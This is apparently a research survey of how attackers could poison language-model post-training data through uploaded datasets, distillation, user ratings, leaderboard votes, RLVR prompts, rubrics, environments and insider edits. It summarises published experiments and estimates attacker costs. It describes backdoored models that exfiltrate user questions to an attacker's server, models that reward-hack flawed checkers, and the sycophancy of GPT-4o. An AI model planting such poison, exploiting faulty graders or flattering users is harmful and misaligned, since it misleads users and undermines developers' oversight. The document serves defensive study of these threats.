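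Phantom transfer depends on the poison rate, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. A set with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. An uploader would need about 860,000 records to reach the same 40 percent of Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT data. Dilution is therefore a good defence against an uploader, but not against the owner of a model that writes most of the answers. Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, but half of its 50,000 records were poisoned, so it doesn't show that a small number of poisoned records would be enough.

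### Choosing records instead of writing them

An uploader can plant a preference without writing or changing a single record. In logit-linear selection, the attacker takes an honest preference dataset and scores each pair with a model, once with an instruction such as "You really love owls" and once without it:

w = [log π(y⁺ | x, s) − log π(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)]

Here s is the instruction, and the other symbols are the same as in the DPO loss. The score is high when the instruction makes the model favour the preferred answer more than it otherwise would. The attacker publishes only the high-scoring pairs, perhaps as a "best of" collection. Every answer and label is genuine, so comparing records with the original dataset would not reveal the attack.

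*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes training five models, four of them unrelated to the scoring model, on such selections. The selections strengthened the chosen trait more than random subsets did. The paper also proposes a defence, SALVE, which searches for an instruction that would explain the data, and it recovered prompts reflecting the hidden trait. Training settings also affect the attack. Feng and colleagues found that it barely worked on one dataset when β in the DPO loss was 0.02 and grew stronger as β rose.

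A model that judges answers can have a similar influence. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write five number sequences per prompt. A copy of the same model, told to love a certain animal, picked the best and worst of the five. After DPO training on these choices, the neutral model's preference for cats rose by 5.5 points relative to a control, and it fell by 7.9 points when the researchers swapped the labels. The effect was weak for pandas.

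The judge picked a winner and a loser from five answers. That allows 20 outcomes, more than the one bit of information per comparison that Magistrali and colleagues describe, so the judge had more influence than one that labels a fixed pair. It also had access to exact probabilities and shared a base model with the student. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the risk from GPT-4.1 judging answers for Olmo.

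### Training on another company's outputs

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Companies routinely distil their own models, but some also copy from competitors without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. In September 2026 a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies, including these three.

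A company that copies a model this way chooses the prompts, but the provider's model writes all the answers, so the provider could poison the copy. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which would have let a hostile provider distort DeepSeek's rewards. To do either, the provider first has to recognise the traffic. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so poisoned answers could have reached those customers too. The distillers also run quality checks to detect countermeasures, according to the three agencies.

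There is evidence that Anthropic has prepared to do something like this. In February 2026 it announced that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the following month the company accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. The programmer alex000kim (2026) found a switch in the code for having Anthropic's servers add descriptions of non-existent tools to the model's instructions. Anyone who recorded the traffic for training would record these decoys too. But Anthropic can turn the feature on or off remotely, so the code does not prove that it was ever used. It is also unclear how much the decoys would harm a model trained on Claude's answers if those answers never used the fake tools.

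Anthropic came closer to altering answers secretly in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. Its announcement, quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, said the model would give less effective help with developing frontier language models, without telling the user. The methods included changing the prompt and steering the model's internal activations, and Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Fortune (2026) reports that the company apologised after protests. It switched to openly passing such requests to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The restriction covered people asking for help with AI development, and Anthropic said its measures against distillation would be visible, so this was not a confirmed case of poisoning through distillation.

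The defences that companies have since described mostly withhold data. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports a reduction of around 90 to 99 percent in harvested data, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes this reduction to restricted access to Claude's reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* also describes stopping a campaign to extract hidden reasoning. None of these accounts confirms that a provider has given a distiller false or slanted answers in order to spoil its model.

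### Poisoned datasets in public use

Reports of malware on a hub are not evidence of poisoned training text. Malware, such as the malicious LiteLLM versions, attacks the computer that runs it, whereas poisoned text does nothing to the computer and would pass a virus scan.

Researchers have publicly released deliberately poisoned post-training datasets. Feng and colleagues, for example, trained on the phantom transfer data published by Draganov and colleagues. Anyone who copied that data into a training mixture and lost track of its source would accidentally spread working poison.

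Wan and colleagues, Kim and Lee, and Draganov and colleagues all made the poison they tested, and none of them reports finding a poisoned dataset that someone had passed off as honest and a developer had then used. But they were running experiments rather than searching dataset hubs, so this is weak evidence that no such dataset exists. A search would also have trouble detecting poison like that in the phantom transfer experiments, where a judge given the target and the method flagged less than 6 percent of the poisoned records.

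## Users who chat and rate answers

A chatbot user needs only an account to attempt poisoning, while an annotator has to get hired and an uploader has to publish a dataset that developers want to use. However, the model writes the answers that users rate, so a user who wants to plant particular content in the training data first has to get the model to produce it.

### What companies collect

Most big chatbot companies train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out. A French comparison, Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026), lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok as training on chats by default, and says Meta's rules differ by country. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reports that researchers found the same default in the policies of all six companies they studied.

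The table draws on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*.

| Chatbot | Training on consumer chats | What a rating adds |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
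| Gemini | On while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | With the setting off, Google may still use the rating and the last 24 hours of chats |
| Claude | On if the user allows it | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Copilot | On unless the user opts out | Microsoft's models can learn from many users' ratings combined |

Claude's default can be described as a required choice or as an opt-out. Each user has had to choose whether to allow training since a change announced in Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) calls this an opt-out system because Anthropic may train on chats unless the user turns the setting off. Grok users who log in can also choose, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

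Opt-outs don't hinder attackers, who will leave training switched on. Limits on training with data from business services matter more. By default, OpenAI does not train on chats sent through its API, the interface that other programs use, and Anthropic left API traffic out of its 2025 change. An attacker automating thousands of chats would therefore usually have to use the consumer app, where the company can look for bots. OpenAI lets API customers opt in, for example by giving feedback in its Playground, a test page for developers.

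Some privacy measures could make poisoning harder to trace. Anthropic separates each rating from the user's ID before using it, and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. As a result, a reviewer who finds one strange conversation can't tell whether the same person submitted 200 more. The company could still search for suspicious accounts before it separates the data from the users' identities.

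Some chats pass through paid reviewers first. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts. For each prompt, a contractor summarises what the user wants, then rates and critiques several generated answers. The contractor sometimes also sees a summary of the user's earlier chats. Anthropic told reporters that it also uses human review for users who have opted in, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). Google's reviewers also suggest better answers.

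When a contractor does the rating, the user controls only the prompt. To plant a false claim, the user would need the contractor to approve it, and a prompt written to produce that claim might look odd. The user's own rating is more useful to an attacker, provided the developer trains on it directly.

### How a user can reward a planted answer

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes how a user could exploit ratings. The attacker writes a prompt that makes the model choose at random between an ordinary answer and the one the attacker wants, then gives the wanted answer a thumbs up and the ordinary one a thumbs down. Training on those ratings makes the wanted answer more likely after that prompt, and the change may carry over to ordinary questions on the same subject.

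Their main experiments use KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), a training method that works with single rated answers. This suits chatbot ratings better than DPO, which needs two answers to the same prompt. The KTO loss for one record is

L = 1 − σ( f β [ log (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) − z₀ ] )

Here f is +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down. The term z₀ measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model on that prompt, and the other symbols are the same as in the DPO loss. Training makes answers with a thumbs up more likely and those with a thumbs down less likely.

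A simplified calculation shows why the attacker wants the model to choose at random. Suppose the model gives the wanted answer with probability p and the ordinary answer otherwise. At the start of training, a thumbs up on the wanted answer raises its log odds in proportion to 1 − p. A thumbs down on the ordinary answer also raises them, in proportion to p. The attacker gets to give the thumbs up with probability p and the thumbs down with probability 1 − p, so the average effect of one chat is proportional to

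p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is largest when p is one half, and about 25 times smaller when p is 1 or 99 percent. The attacker has nothing to reward if the model never writes the wanted answer, and a reward changes almost nothing if the model always writes it.

Real models came fairly close to an even split. Given such prompts, GPT-5 produced the wanted answer 43 percent of the time, Qwen 2.5 7B 47 percent, and Zephyr 7B 68 percent. By the formula, even Zephyr's rate gives 87 percent of the largest possible effect.

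The formula covers only the attacker's own prompt, though. A model could learn to favour one option in this artificial choice and still answer everyone else's questions as before.

### What the poisoned models learned

To test whether the change carries over, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr on sets of 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback, the preference dataset also used in PoisonBench. They then tested the model without the attacker's prompt, on both two-option and open-ended questions.

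| What the attacker planted | What the attacker controls | Chosen from two options | Appeared in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about an invented animal | Whole records | 97% | 93% |
| The same claim | Prompts and ratings | 51% | Almost never |
| The same claim, with the target question added to each prompt | Prompts and ratings | 65% | Almost never |
| False financial news | Prompts and ratings | 81% | Almost never |
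| Insecure code | Prompts and ratings | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the claim about the animal 5 percent of the time and the false financial news 34 percent of the time. After the attack, it chose the animal claim 51 percent of the time. Random guessing between two options would give 50 percent, so the model had stopped rejecting the claim but did not reliably prefer it. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

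The false facts hardly ever appeared in answers to open-ended questions, which are closer to what most users ask. When Hillel and colleagues tried sets of up to 5,000 records, with up to 40 percent poisoned, the model went back to its original answers. The false claims appeared in 16 percent of answers only when the team poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 records.

The models for the open-ended tests were trained with a learning rate five times lower and three passes through the data instead of one, because KTO training could otherwise make them collapse. These settings may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of test, but probably not most of it, since an attacker who wrote whole records got the false claim into 93 percent of open-ended answers.

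Insecure code was the exception, and Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to replace what it has learned about the world. The model could already write both the safe and the unsafe version, so training only had to make the unsafe one more likely. This makes the attack more worrying for coding assistants than for factual question answering, although the experiment covered only one security flaw.

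The effect was much smaller with DPO. The same attack on the invented animal gave 11 percent on two-option questions and 5 percent on open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, which is hard to accept because KTO reached 51 to 65 percent on the two-option questions. They don't make clear whether 11 percent is the total or the increase over the original model, but it is far below the KTO result either way. They matched the training settings for the two methods as closely as they could, so the attack might work better with settings chosen for DPO.

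In the tests with financial news, the model still chose the false news 73 percent of the time after training on 100 poisoned records diluted with 10,000 clean ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned records, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. But their clean data was general and would rarely have contradicted the planted news. On a live chatbot, many people ask about the stock market and could give correct answers a thumbs up. An invented animal would draw no such competing feedback, but few people would ever ask about it.

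### From 200 records to rated chats

The experiment starts with 200 poisoned records already in the training set. Hillel and colleagues assembled those records with a script to resemble a user's logs, so they didn't test whether real ratings would get that far. An attacker would face several obstacles that the experiment left out:

- **Sampling.** A company can train on a small share of the ratings it receives, and the attacker doesn't know which ones it will pick or when.
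- **Duplicate detection.** The poisoned prompts closely resemble one another, so a filter could reduce 200 of them to a handful. An attacker could vary the wording. Mixing several wordings did slightly better than using one in the open-ended tests, and made no significant difference in the two-option tests.
- **Account limits.** A company can restrict how many chats or ratings it accepts from one account, or ignore ratings from new accounts.
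- **Mixed objectives.** Commercial developers can combine user ratings with paid annotators' judgements, safety data and automatic checks, whose effects may swamp or oppose the poison. Hillel and colleagues trained on ratings alone, and used LoRA.

Sampling is the easiest of these to quantify. If a share s of rated chats reaches training, an attacker needs about 200 / s rated chats to place 200 records. The last column assumes that each account rates 20 answers a day for 30 days, or 600 in total.

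| Share that reaches training | Rated chats needed | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 1 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 4 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 34 |
| 0.4%, roughly the share of WildChat in Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning | 50,000 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 334 |

If filters then remove half of the poisoned records, all these numbers double. If the attacker also rates only the wanted answers, and the model produces them half the time, only the number of chats doubles again.

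None of the policies described above gives the real share of ratings used for training, but we can roughly guess it for a chatbot as large as ChatGPT, which has more than 900 million users according to Cox. Suppose one user in a hundred rates one answer a week, which makes 9 million ratings a week, or 90 million in ten weeks. If the developer trained on a million of them, the share would be 1.1 percent, and the attacker would need about 18,000 rated chats from 30 accounts. One determined person could probably manage that with automation if the company didn't notice.

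The 200 surviving records would then make up 0.02 percent of the ratings used. The lowest poison rate that Hillel and colleagues report for the financial news is about 1 percent, fifty times as high. If the attack depends only on the number of poisoned records, it might still work at 0.02 percent, but their experiment provides no direct evidence of this.

### The sycophancy rollback

In April 2025, user ratings helped change a deployed model's behavior, with no attacker involved. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users complained that the updated model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April.

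OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automatic tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update.

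This is good evidence that ratings can affect how a deployed model treats everyone, and that a developer's usual tests can miss the change. It is weaker evidence of what an attacker could do. OpenAI had also changed how it used memory and newer data, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. The ratings that favoured agreeable answers came from ordinary users of a very popular product, and a few dozen fake accounts could not produce as many. An attacker would have a better chance on a subject that few other people rate.

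Paid reviewers may now correct some of this bias. The documents that Cox saw show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic.

### Coordinated ratings and leaderboard votes

Groups of users were trying to corrupt chatbots before modern language models existed. In March 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a Twitter chatbot, within a day of launch because it was posting racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the worst messages came from a feature that repeated whatever users typed, so Tay is a doubtful example of poisoned training.

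A coordinated group could skew ratings without fake accounts. Fans of a politician or customers of a company could agree to give high ratings to answers that flatter the politician or company, and each rating would come from a real person with a normal history. Their influence would depend on how many other people rate answers on the same subject.

Suppose 500 honest comparisons concern a little-known company, and 80 percent favour an accurate answer over a flattering one. The best-fitting reward model scores the accurate answer higher by log(400/100), or about 1.4. If a group adds 1,000 votes for the flattering answer, the gap becomes log(400/1,100), or about −1.0, and the ranking reverses. With 50,000 honest comparisons, the same 1,000 votes would reduce the gap only from 1.4 to 1.3.

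Coordinated voters can also poison preference data through public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank models, but its operators have also published large collections of them with the prompts and answers. Each record has everything a developer needs to run DPO or train a reward model. A voter has almost the same access as the workers who produced HH-RLHF, but doesn't need to be hired.

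Voters have a commercial reason to cheat, since a high rank is good publicity. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could identify which model had written an answer with more than 95 percent accuracy. In a simulation of the site, about a thousand votes for or against a chosen model were enough to change the rankings.

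Votes cast only to raise a model's ranking could also poison training. If a developer trained on 100,000 published votes and 1,000 of them were cast this way, 1 percent of the data would favour that model regardless of the quality of its answers. A reward model might then learn a slight preference for that model's style.

A voter who wanted to plant a claim could use the method of Hillel and colleagues. A vote would be useful only when exactly one of the two models gave the wanted answer, which would happen in about half the chats if each model gave it half the time. The weak DPO result suggests that this would take many more than a few hundred votes, at least for a false fact. Neither Hillel and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report that coordinated votes have changed a commercial model in this way.

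Huang and colleagues recommend making votes harder to fake, for example by requiring logins and limiting how often one person can vote. These measures work against one person with many accounts, but do little to stop a thousand real supporters who vote once each.

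## Prompts, graders and environments for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker applies the same test to every answer the model writes to a prompt. Someone who supplies the prompt or the test can therefore influence many answers without writing any of them, whereas a chat user's rating affects one answer.

### From four answers to one update

GRPO compares a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those whose rewards beat the average. Olmo 3 simply subtracts the average from each reward, but the original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation:

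Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model writes four answers to a math problem and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If two answers were right, each right answer would get 1 and each wrong answer −1. In the first case, Olmo 3's simpler formula would give 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one.

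If a share f of the group earns the reward, the total push towards those answers, as a fraction of the group, is

f × A = √(f(1 − f))

This is largest when f is one half. As with rated chats, an attacker therefore gains the most from a prompt that produces the wanted answer about half the time.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if the checker tests only the final number, training also reinforces the reasoning, the tone and anything else that came with a right answer.

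### Who writes the tasks

| What a supplier provides | Typical suppliers | What a dishonest supplier could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Dataset authors, contractors, language models | Add a trigger or a harmful request |
| Reference solutions | Dataset authors, contractors | Reward a wrong answer |
| Test programs | Dataset authors, language models, startups | Accept flawed code |
| Rubrics (lists of criteria for judging answers) | Professionals hired through data vendors | Reward chosen content |
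| Simulated environments | Startups, data vendors, software companies, a laboratory's own staff | Control both what the model sees and how it is scored |

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment startups for the research group Epoch AI. An environment is the setting in which a model acts, such as a copy of a shopping website, and each task in it has a prompt and a grader. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and one researcher had seen contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000. At those prices, a contract spent entirely on tasks would buy between 150 and 2,500 of them.

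Exclusive tasks cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, so laboratories have a reason to buy tasks that their competitors also use. A dishonest supplier could then poison several models with the same tasks. Some laboratories also use models' successful attempts at tasks as demonstrations for SFT, so a poisoned task could affect that stage too.

Investors expect this market to grow. Bespoke Labs, one of the startups, raised $40 million from investors including insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026).

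### A backdoor that leaves the checker alone

Sanderson and colleagues argue that GRPO resists preference poisoning because it uses no external preference labels. However, in *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to plant a backdoor without changing the checker.

In one threat model, the attacker can add records to the training set but cannot alter the checker that scores answers, and may not know which model the developer is training. Each added record holds a prompt and a correct reference answer. The prompt combines an ordinary problem with a harmful request, and long instructions lead the model either to answer both or to refuse both. If the model answers both, the checker finds the correct solution to the ordinary problem and gives a reward. If the model refuses, the checker finds no solution and gives no reward. The checker works as designed, but training reinforces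 the harmful answer along with the correct one.

The attack needs prompts that the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. Guo and colleagues tried candidates on several Llama 3 models and kept those that had produced answers that were both harmful and correct. They then picked the 200 whose results varied most. Without the first filter, the backdoor's success rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 59 to 9 percent.

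A buyer's quality checks might favour prompts with mixed results. People told Barber and Denain that they wanted tasks the model solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, and might drop a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time.

Guo and colleagues added their 200 records to sets of 8,000 mathematics, 10,000 programming and 13,000 science problems. The poison rate for mathematics was about 2.4 percent, although they describe the rate as under 2 percent. Training ran for five epochs with eight answers per prompt, so the checker scored about 8,000 answers to poisoned prompts. The table shows how often, after training on mathematics, the trigger produced a harmful answer in at least one of eight attempts.

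| Model | Clean training | Poisoned training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 13.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 11.2% | 64.3% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 25.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 10.7% | 75.7% |

Results were similar for science and programming. Without the trigger, the poisoned models scored within 0.6 points of the cleanly trained models on safety and within 1.4 points on task accuracy.

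Allowing eight attempts makes the attack look stronger than allowing one. The average harmfulness score is probably a better guide to a single attempt, and it rose from 0.05 to 0.35 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Four defences had little effect. On the smallest Qwen model, they lowered the attack's success rate from 68.9 percent to between 56.5 and 61.5 percent. Two add text to the prompt. Of the others, CleanGen compares the model's output with another model's, and CROW briefly retrains the model on 100 clean examples. CleanGen and CROW worked much better against a backdoor planted through supervised fine-tuning, cutting its success rate from 78.8 percent to 28.5 and 23.5 percent respectively.

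None of the four defences inspects the training data, where this attack is easiest to see. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their long instructions are easier to detect than a short trigger. An attacker who can write demonstrations might prefer SFT, which had a similar effect with about 50 records.

The two claims are compatible because they concern different fields in the data. GRPO with a rule-based checker has no preference labels for a rater to flip, but a dataset author can still write prompts. Sanderson and colleagues' argument therefore shows that this kind of training resists preference poisoning, but not that it resists poisoning in general.

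### Clean training that strengthens earlier poison

Clean prompts and an uncompromised grader don't protect a model that someone poisoned earlier. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned SFT data to teach models to send questions to an attacker's server. After SFT, the models did this at most 0.2 percent of the time. The server returned correct answers, so these rare calls earned higher rewards than the models' own attempts, and reinforcement learning with GRPO made them common.

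Qwen3-8B made no calls during the first 144 steps of reinforcement learning, but by step 300 it was making them on nearly every training prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, ended up making calls on about 98 percent of training prompts. On questions from other datasets, Qwen made calls about 20 percent of the time and Haiku about 13 percent. Each call gave the attacker a copy of the user's question.

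A version with a trigger was harder to notice. The trigger was a formatting instruction common in public multiple-choice datasets, so an attacker who hadn't seen the reinforcement learning prompts could still expect it to appear in them. In tests on other datasets, Qwen called the server on about 30 percent of prompts with the trigger and none without it. Haiku called it on 73 percent of prompts with the trigger and 7 percent without it.

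The server could also change the model's opinions. When it sent Qwen a request to copy a product recommendation into its answers, Qwen mentioned the brand in 68 percent of its answers to new questions about 3D printers, up from 7 percent. Haiku identified the request as advertising and refused to copy the recommendation.

The attack works only if the training environment allows internet access and the server gives better answers than the model. In the experiment, the server could look up the answer to every training question, which is realistic only if the developer uses public datasets. The version without a trigger failed when SFT used a 2 percent poison rate, because the behaviour was too weak for GRPO to amplify.

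Blocking internet access during training would stop this version. Reviewers could also catch it by looking for unusual tool use in the transcripts, but general safety checks did badly. In a sample of 409 transcripts, the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged none of the calls. A language model auditor gave 22 warnings, of which only one was correct.

### Answers from untrusted computers

Sanderson and colleagues assume that the developer can trust whoever runs the computers. In decentralised training, computers with different owners generate answers and exchange them as text, so a dishonest participant can write answers directly, which RLVR normally prevents.

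*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested an attack by one of four participants training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. The dishonest participant shared correct solutions that also contained something the checker ignored.

| What the attacker added | Effect on the honest participants' models |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | Appeared in almost all answers within 40 iterations |
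| A false sum in the working | About 90% attack success |
| A code library that the attacker might own | Appeared in over 50% of programs |
| Extra length | Answers more than doubled in length |

The attacker's solution with the false sum still earned the full reward because its final answer was correct, which shows how little the reasoning affects such a checker's score. A library is more dangerous, because its owner could add malicious code after the model's release.

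The attack's strength depends on how participants divide the work. A very small share of dishonest participants has no effect if everyone answers the same prompts. But if each participant answers different prompts, the attacker writes the whole group of answers to a prompt, and even a small share does almost as much damage as a larger one. The attacker can fill half of each group with nonsense that earns no reward, so that training pushes the model as strongly as possible towards the poisoned half.

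Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. When all participants run the same model, each can check that every token it receives is among the model's 50 most likely. This stopped the phrase and the library but not the false sum, since the model already made that mistake occasionally. The other defence used a larger model as a judge. It stopped the phrase and the library, and the models eventually unlearned the false sum, but it rejected about a quarter of good, honest solutions. Neither defence stopped the long answers, though a length limit would help.

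This threat lies mostly in the future. Blagoev and colleagues knew of a few test systems but none that pays participants. A laboratory that generates all its own answers isn't exposed to it.

### Random mistakes and chosen mistakes

Checkers make mistakes even when nobody tampers with them. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of these errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often errors occur.

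Suppose a checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, at random. A wrong answer then earns an average reward of ρ⁺, and a right one earns 1 − ρ⁻. GRPO compares answers with one another, so what matters is the gap:

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A checker that accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of right ones has a J of 0.7. Training still moves in the right direction, but with a weaker signal. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions. A Qwen model still reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 percent after clean training, but a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30 percent.

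Corrupted answer keys can also do limited damage. In another study, researchers replaced correct keys with wrong answers that the model had given. Replacing 10 percent of the keys lowered scores on five mathematics tests by an average of 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered scores by an average of 9.8 points.

An attacker who can write the checker can do better by planting an error that the model can learn to exploit. In one experiment, the checker accepted any answer containing a certain word. The model learned to write the word instead of solving the problem, and its accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent.

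J can make a checker with this kind of error look almost perfect. If one wrong answer in 1,000 contains the word before training, ρ⁺ is 0.001 and J is 0.999. Training then makes the word common, which raises the error rate. The attacker needs a word that the model already uses sometimes, or a prompt that brings it out.

A developer would notice such a collapse in accuracy, so a saboteur who wants the poisoned model to reach users would need to preserve its accuracy, as Guo and colleagues did.

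A flaw planted in a test could pass for an honest mistake. For 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, an automated attacker in one audit found a program that passed the tests despite being known to be wrong. A reviewer who finds a gap in a test has little reason to suspect sabotage, but fixing the gap works whether or not someone planted it. In another study, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs.

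### Authors of rubrics and environments

Much professional work, such as writing a legal memo, has no single right answer for a program to check. A language model can instead score answers against a rubric. Josh Dzieza of The Verge interviewed more than 30 workers for the feature that 凤凰网 published in Chinese. Teams of professionals write and review rubrics. They also act out the work of an imaginary company and produce a hundred or more documents, which another team uses to build tasks.

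Flipping a label affects one comparison between two finished answers, whereas the grader applies each criterion in a prompt's rubric to every answer the model writes to that prompt. With eight answers per prompt in each of five epochs, as in the experiments of Guo and colleagues, one criterion would affect 40 scores.

The author can also reward content that no existing answer contains, such as a recommendation for a particular company. The model still has to produce such content occasionally before training can reinforce it. But the same person sometimes also writes the prompt and the ideal answer, and can then choose a subject where the recommendation would come up naturally.

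A planted criterion can matter even if it is worth few points. Suppose four answers each score 0.8 on the honest criteria, and one gains another 0.1 from the planted criterion. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives that answer an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as if one answer were right and the other three wrong. If the honest criteria also separate the answers, the planted one has less influence. Without the division, as in Olmo 3, the favoured answer's advantage would be only 0.075.

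The nearest experiments altered the grading more broadly. In one described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers gave a judge model eight biases, and models in training learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps. An auditing program that knew nothing about the judge flagged all six cases. In another experiment, reversing the meaning of rubrics cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9. An insider who controls the grader could change the grading that broadly, but a contractor writes only a small part of the rubrics. None of these experiments tests how many planted criteria it would take to change a model's behaviour on tasks that honest people wrote.

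An environment's author has wider access than a rubric's author. *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) describes a shared format in which authors define how a task behaves and what feedback the model gets, then package it for others to run. A buyer therefore receives software as well as data and has to inspect both.

Buyers already check environments for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without solving the task. These checks could catch a carelessly written grader but miss a task that rewards only correct solutions while also encouraging something harmful, such as using the attacker's code library. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained models on AI agent tasks with faulty checkers, so the evidence for this attack route comes from simpler problems and from audits.

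None of the reporting on this market describes a supplier deliberately planting a criterion or a task. Contractors may struggle to stay on one project long enough to plant one. In an essay excerpted by Longreads, a screenwriter who wrote rubrics describes losing seven jobs on four platforms between February and April 2026.

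## Employees, intruders and compromised models inside a laboratory

Unlike an outsider, someone who can edit the final training file can be sure that the laboratory will train on the poisoned data, so s in the formula for the achievable count becomes 1. If the edit comes after the last review, q is close to 1 as well. An employee with write access would need one short script to place 200 poisoned ratings, whereas a chatbot user might need dozens of accounts.

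Someone with edit access can also choose the stage and timing of the poisoning. An employee who can read the training schedule can keep poisoned data away from the end of a run, where a falling learning rate would weaken its effect. They can also train a model on the finished preference data and use it to choose which records to alter, as Pathmanathan and colleagues did.

An insider can gain even more influence by changing the instructions for language models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Such models score answers to about 50,000 of Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning prompts. If the scoring models all follow the same instructions and Olmo writes eight answers to each prompt, one sentence added to those instructions affects about 400,000 scores in a single pass through the prompts.

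Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that an insider can also read the filters and write data that gets through them. They think laboratories probably vet post-training data less strictly than web text, because developers expect attacks from the internet more than from their own staff, but they offer no measurements. Their claim that poisoning most post-training data requires inside access is too strong, because annotators, vendors and dataset authors supply so much of it.

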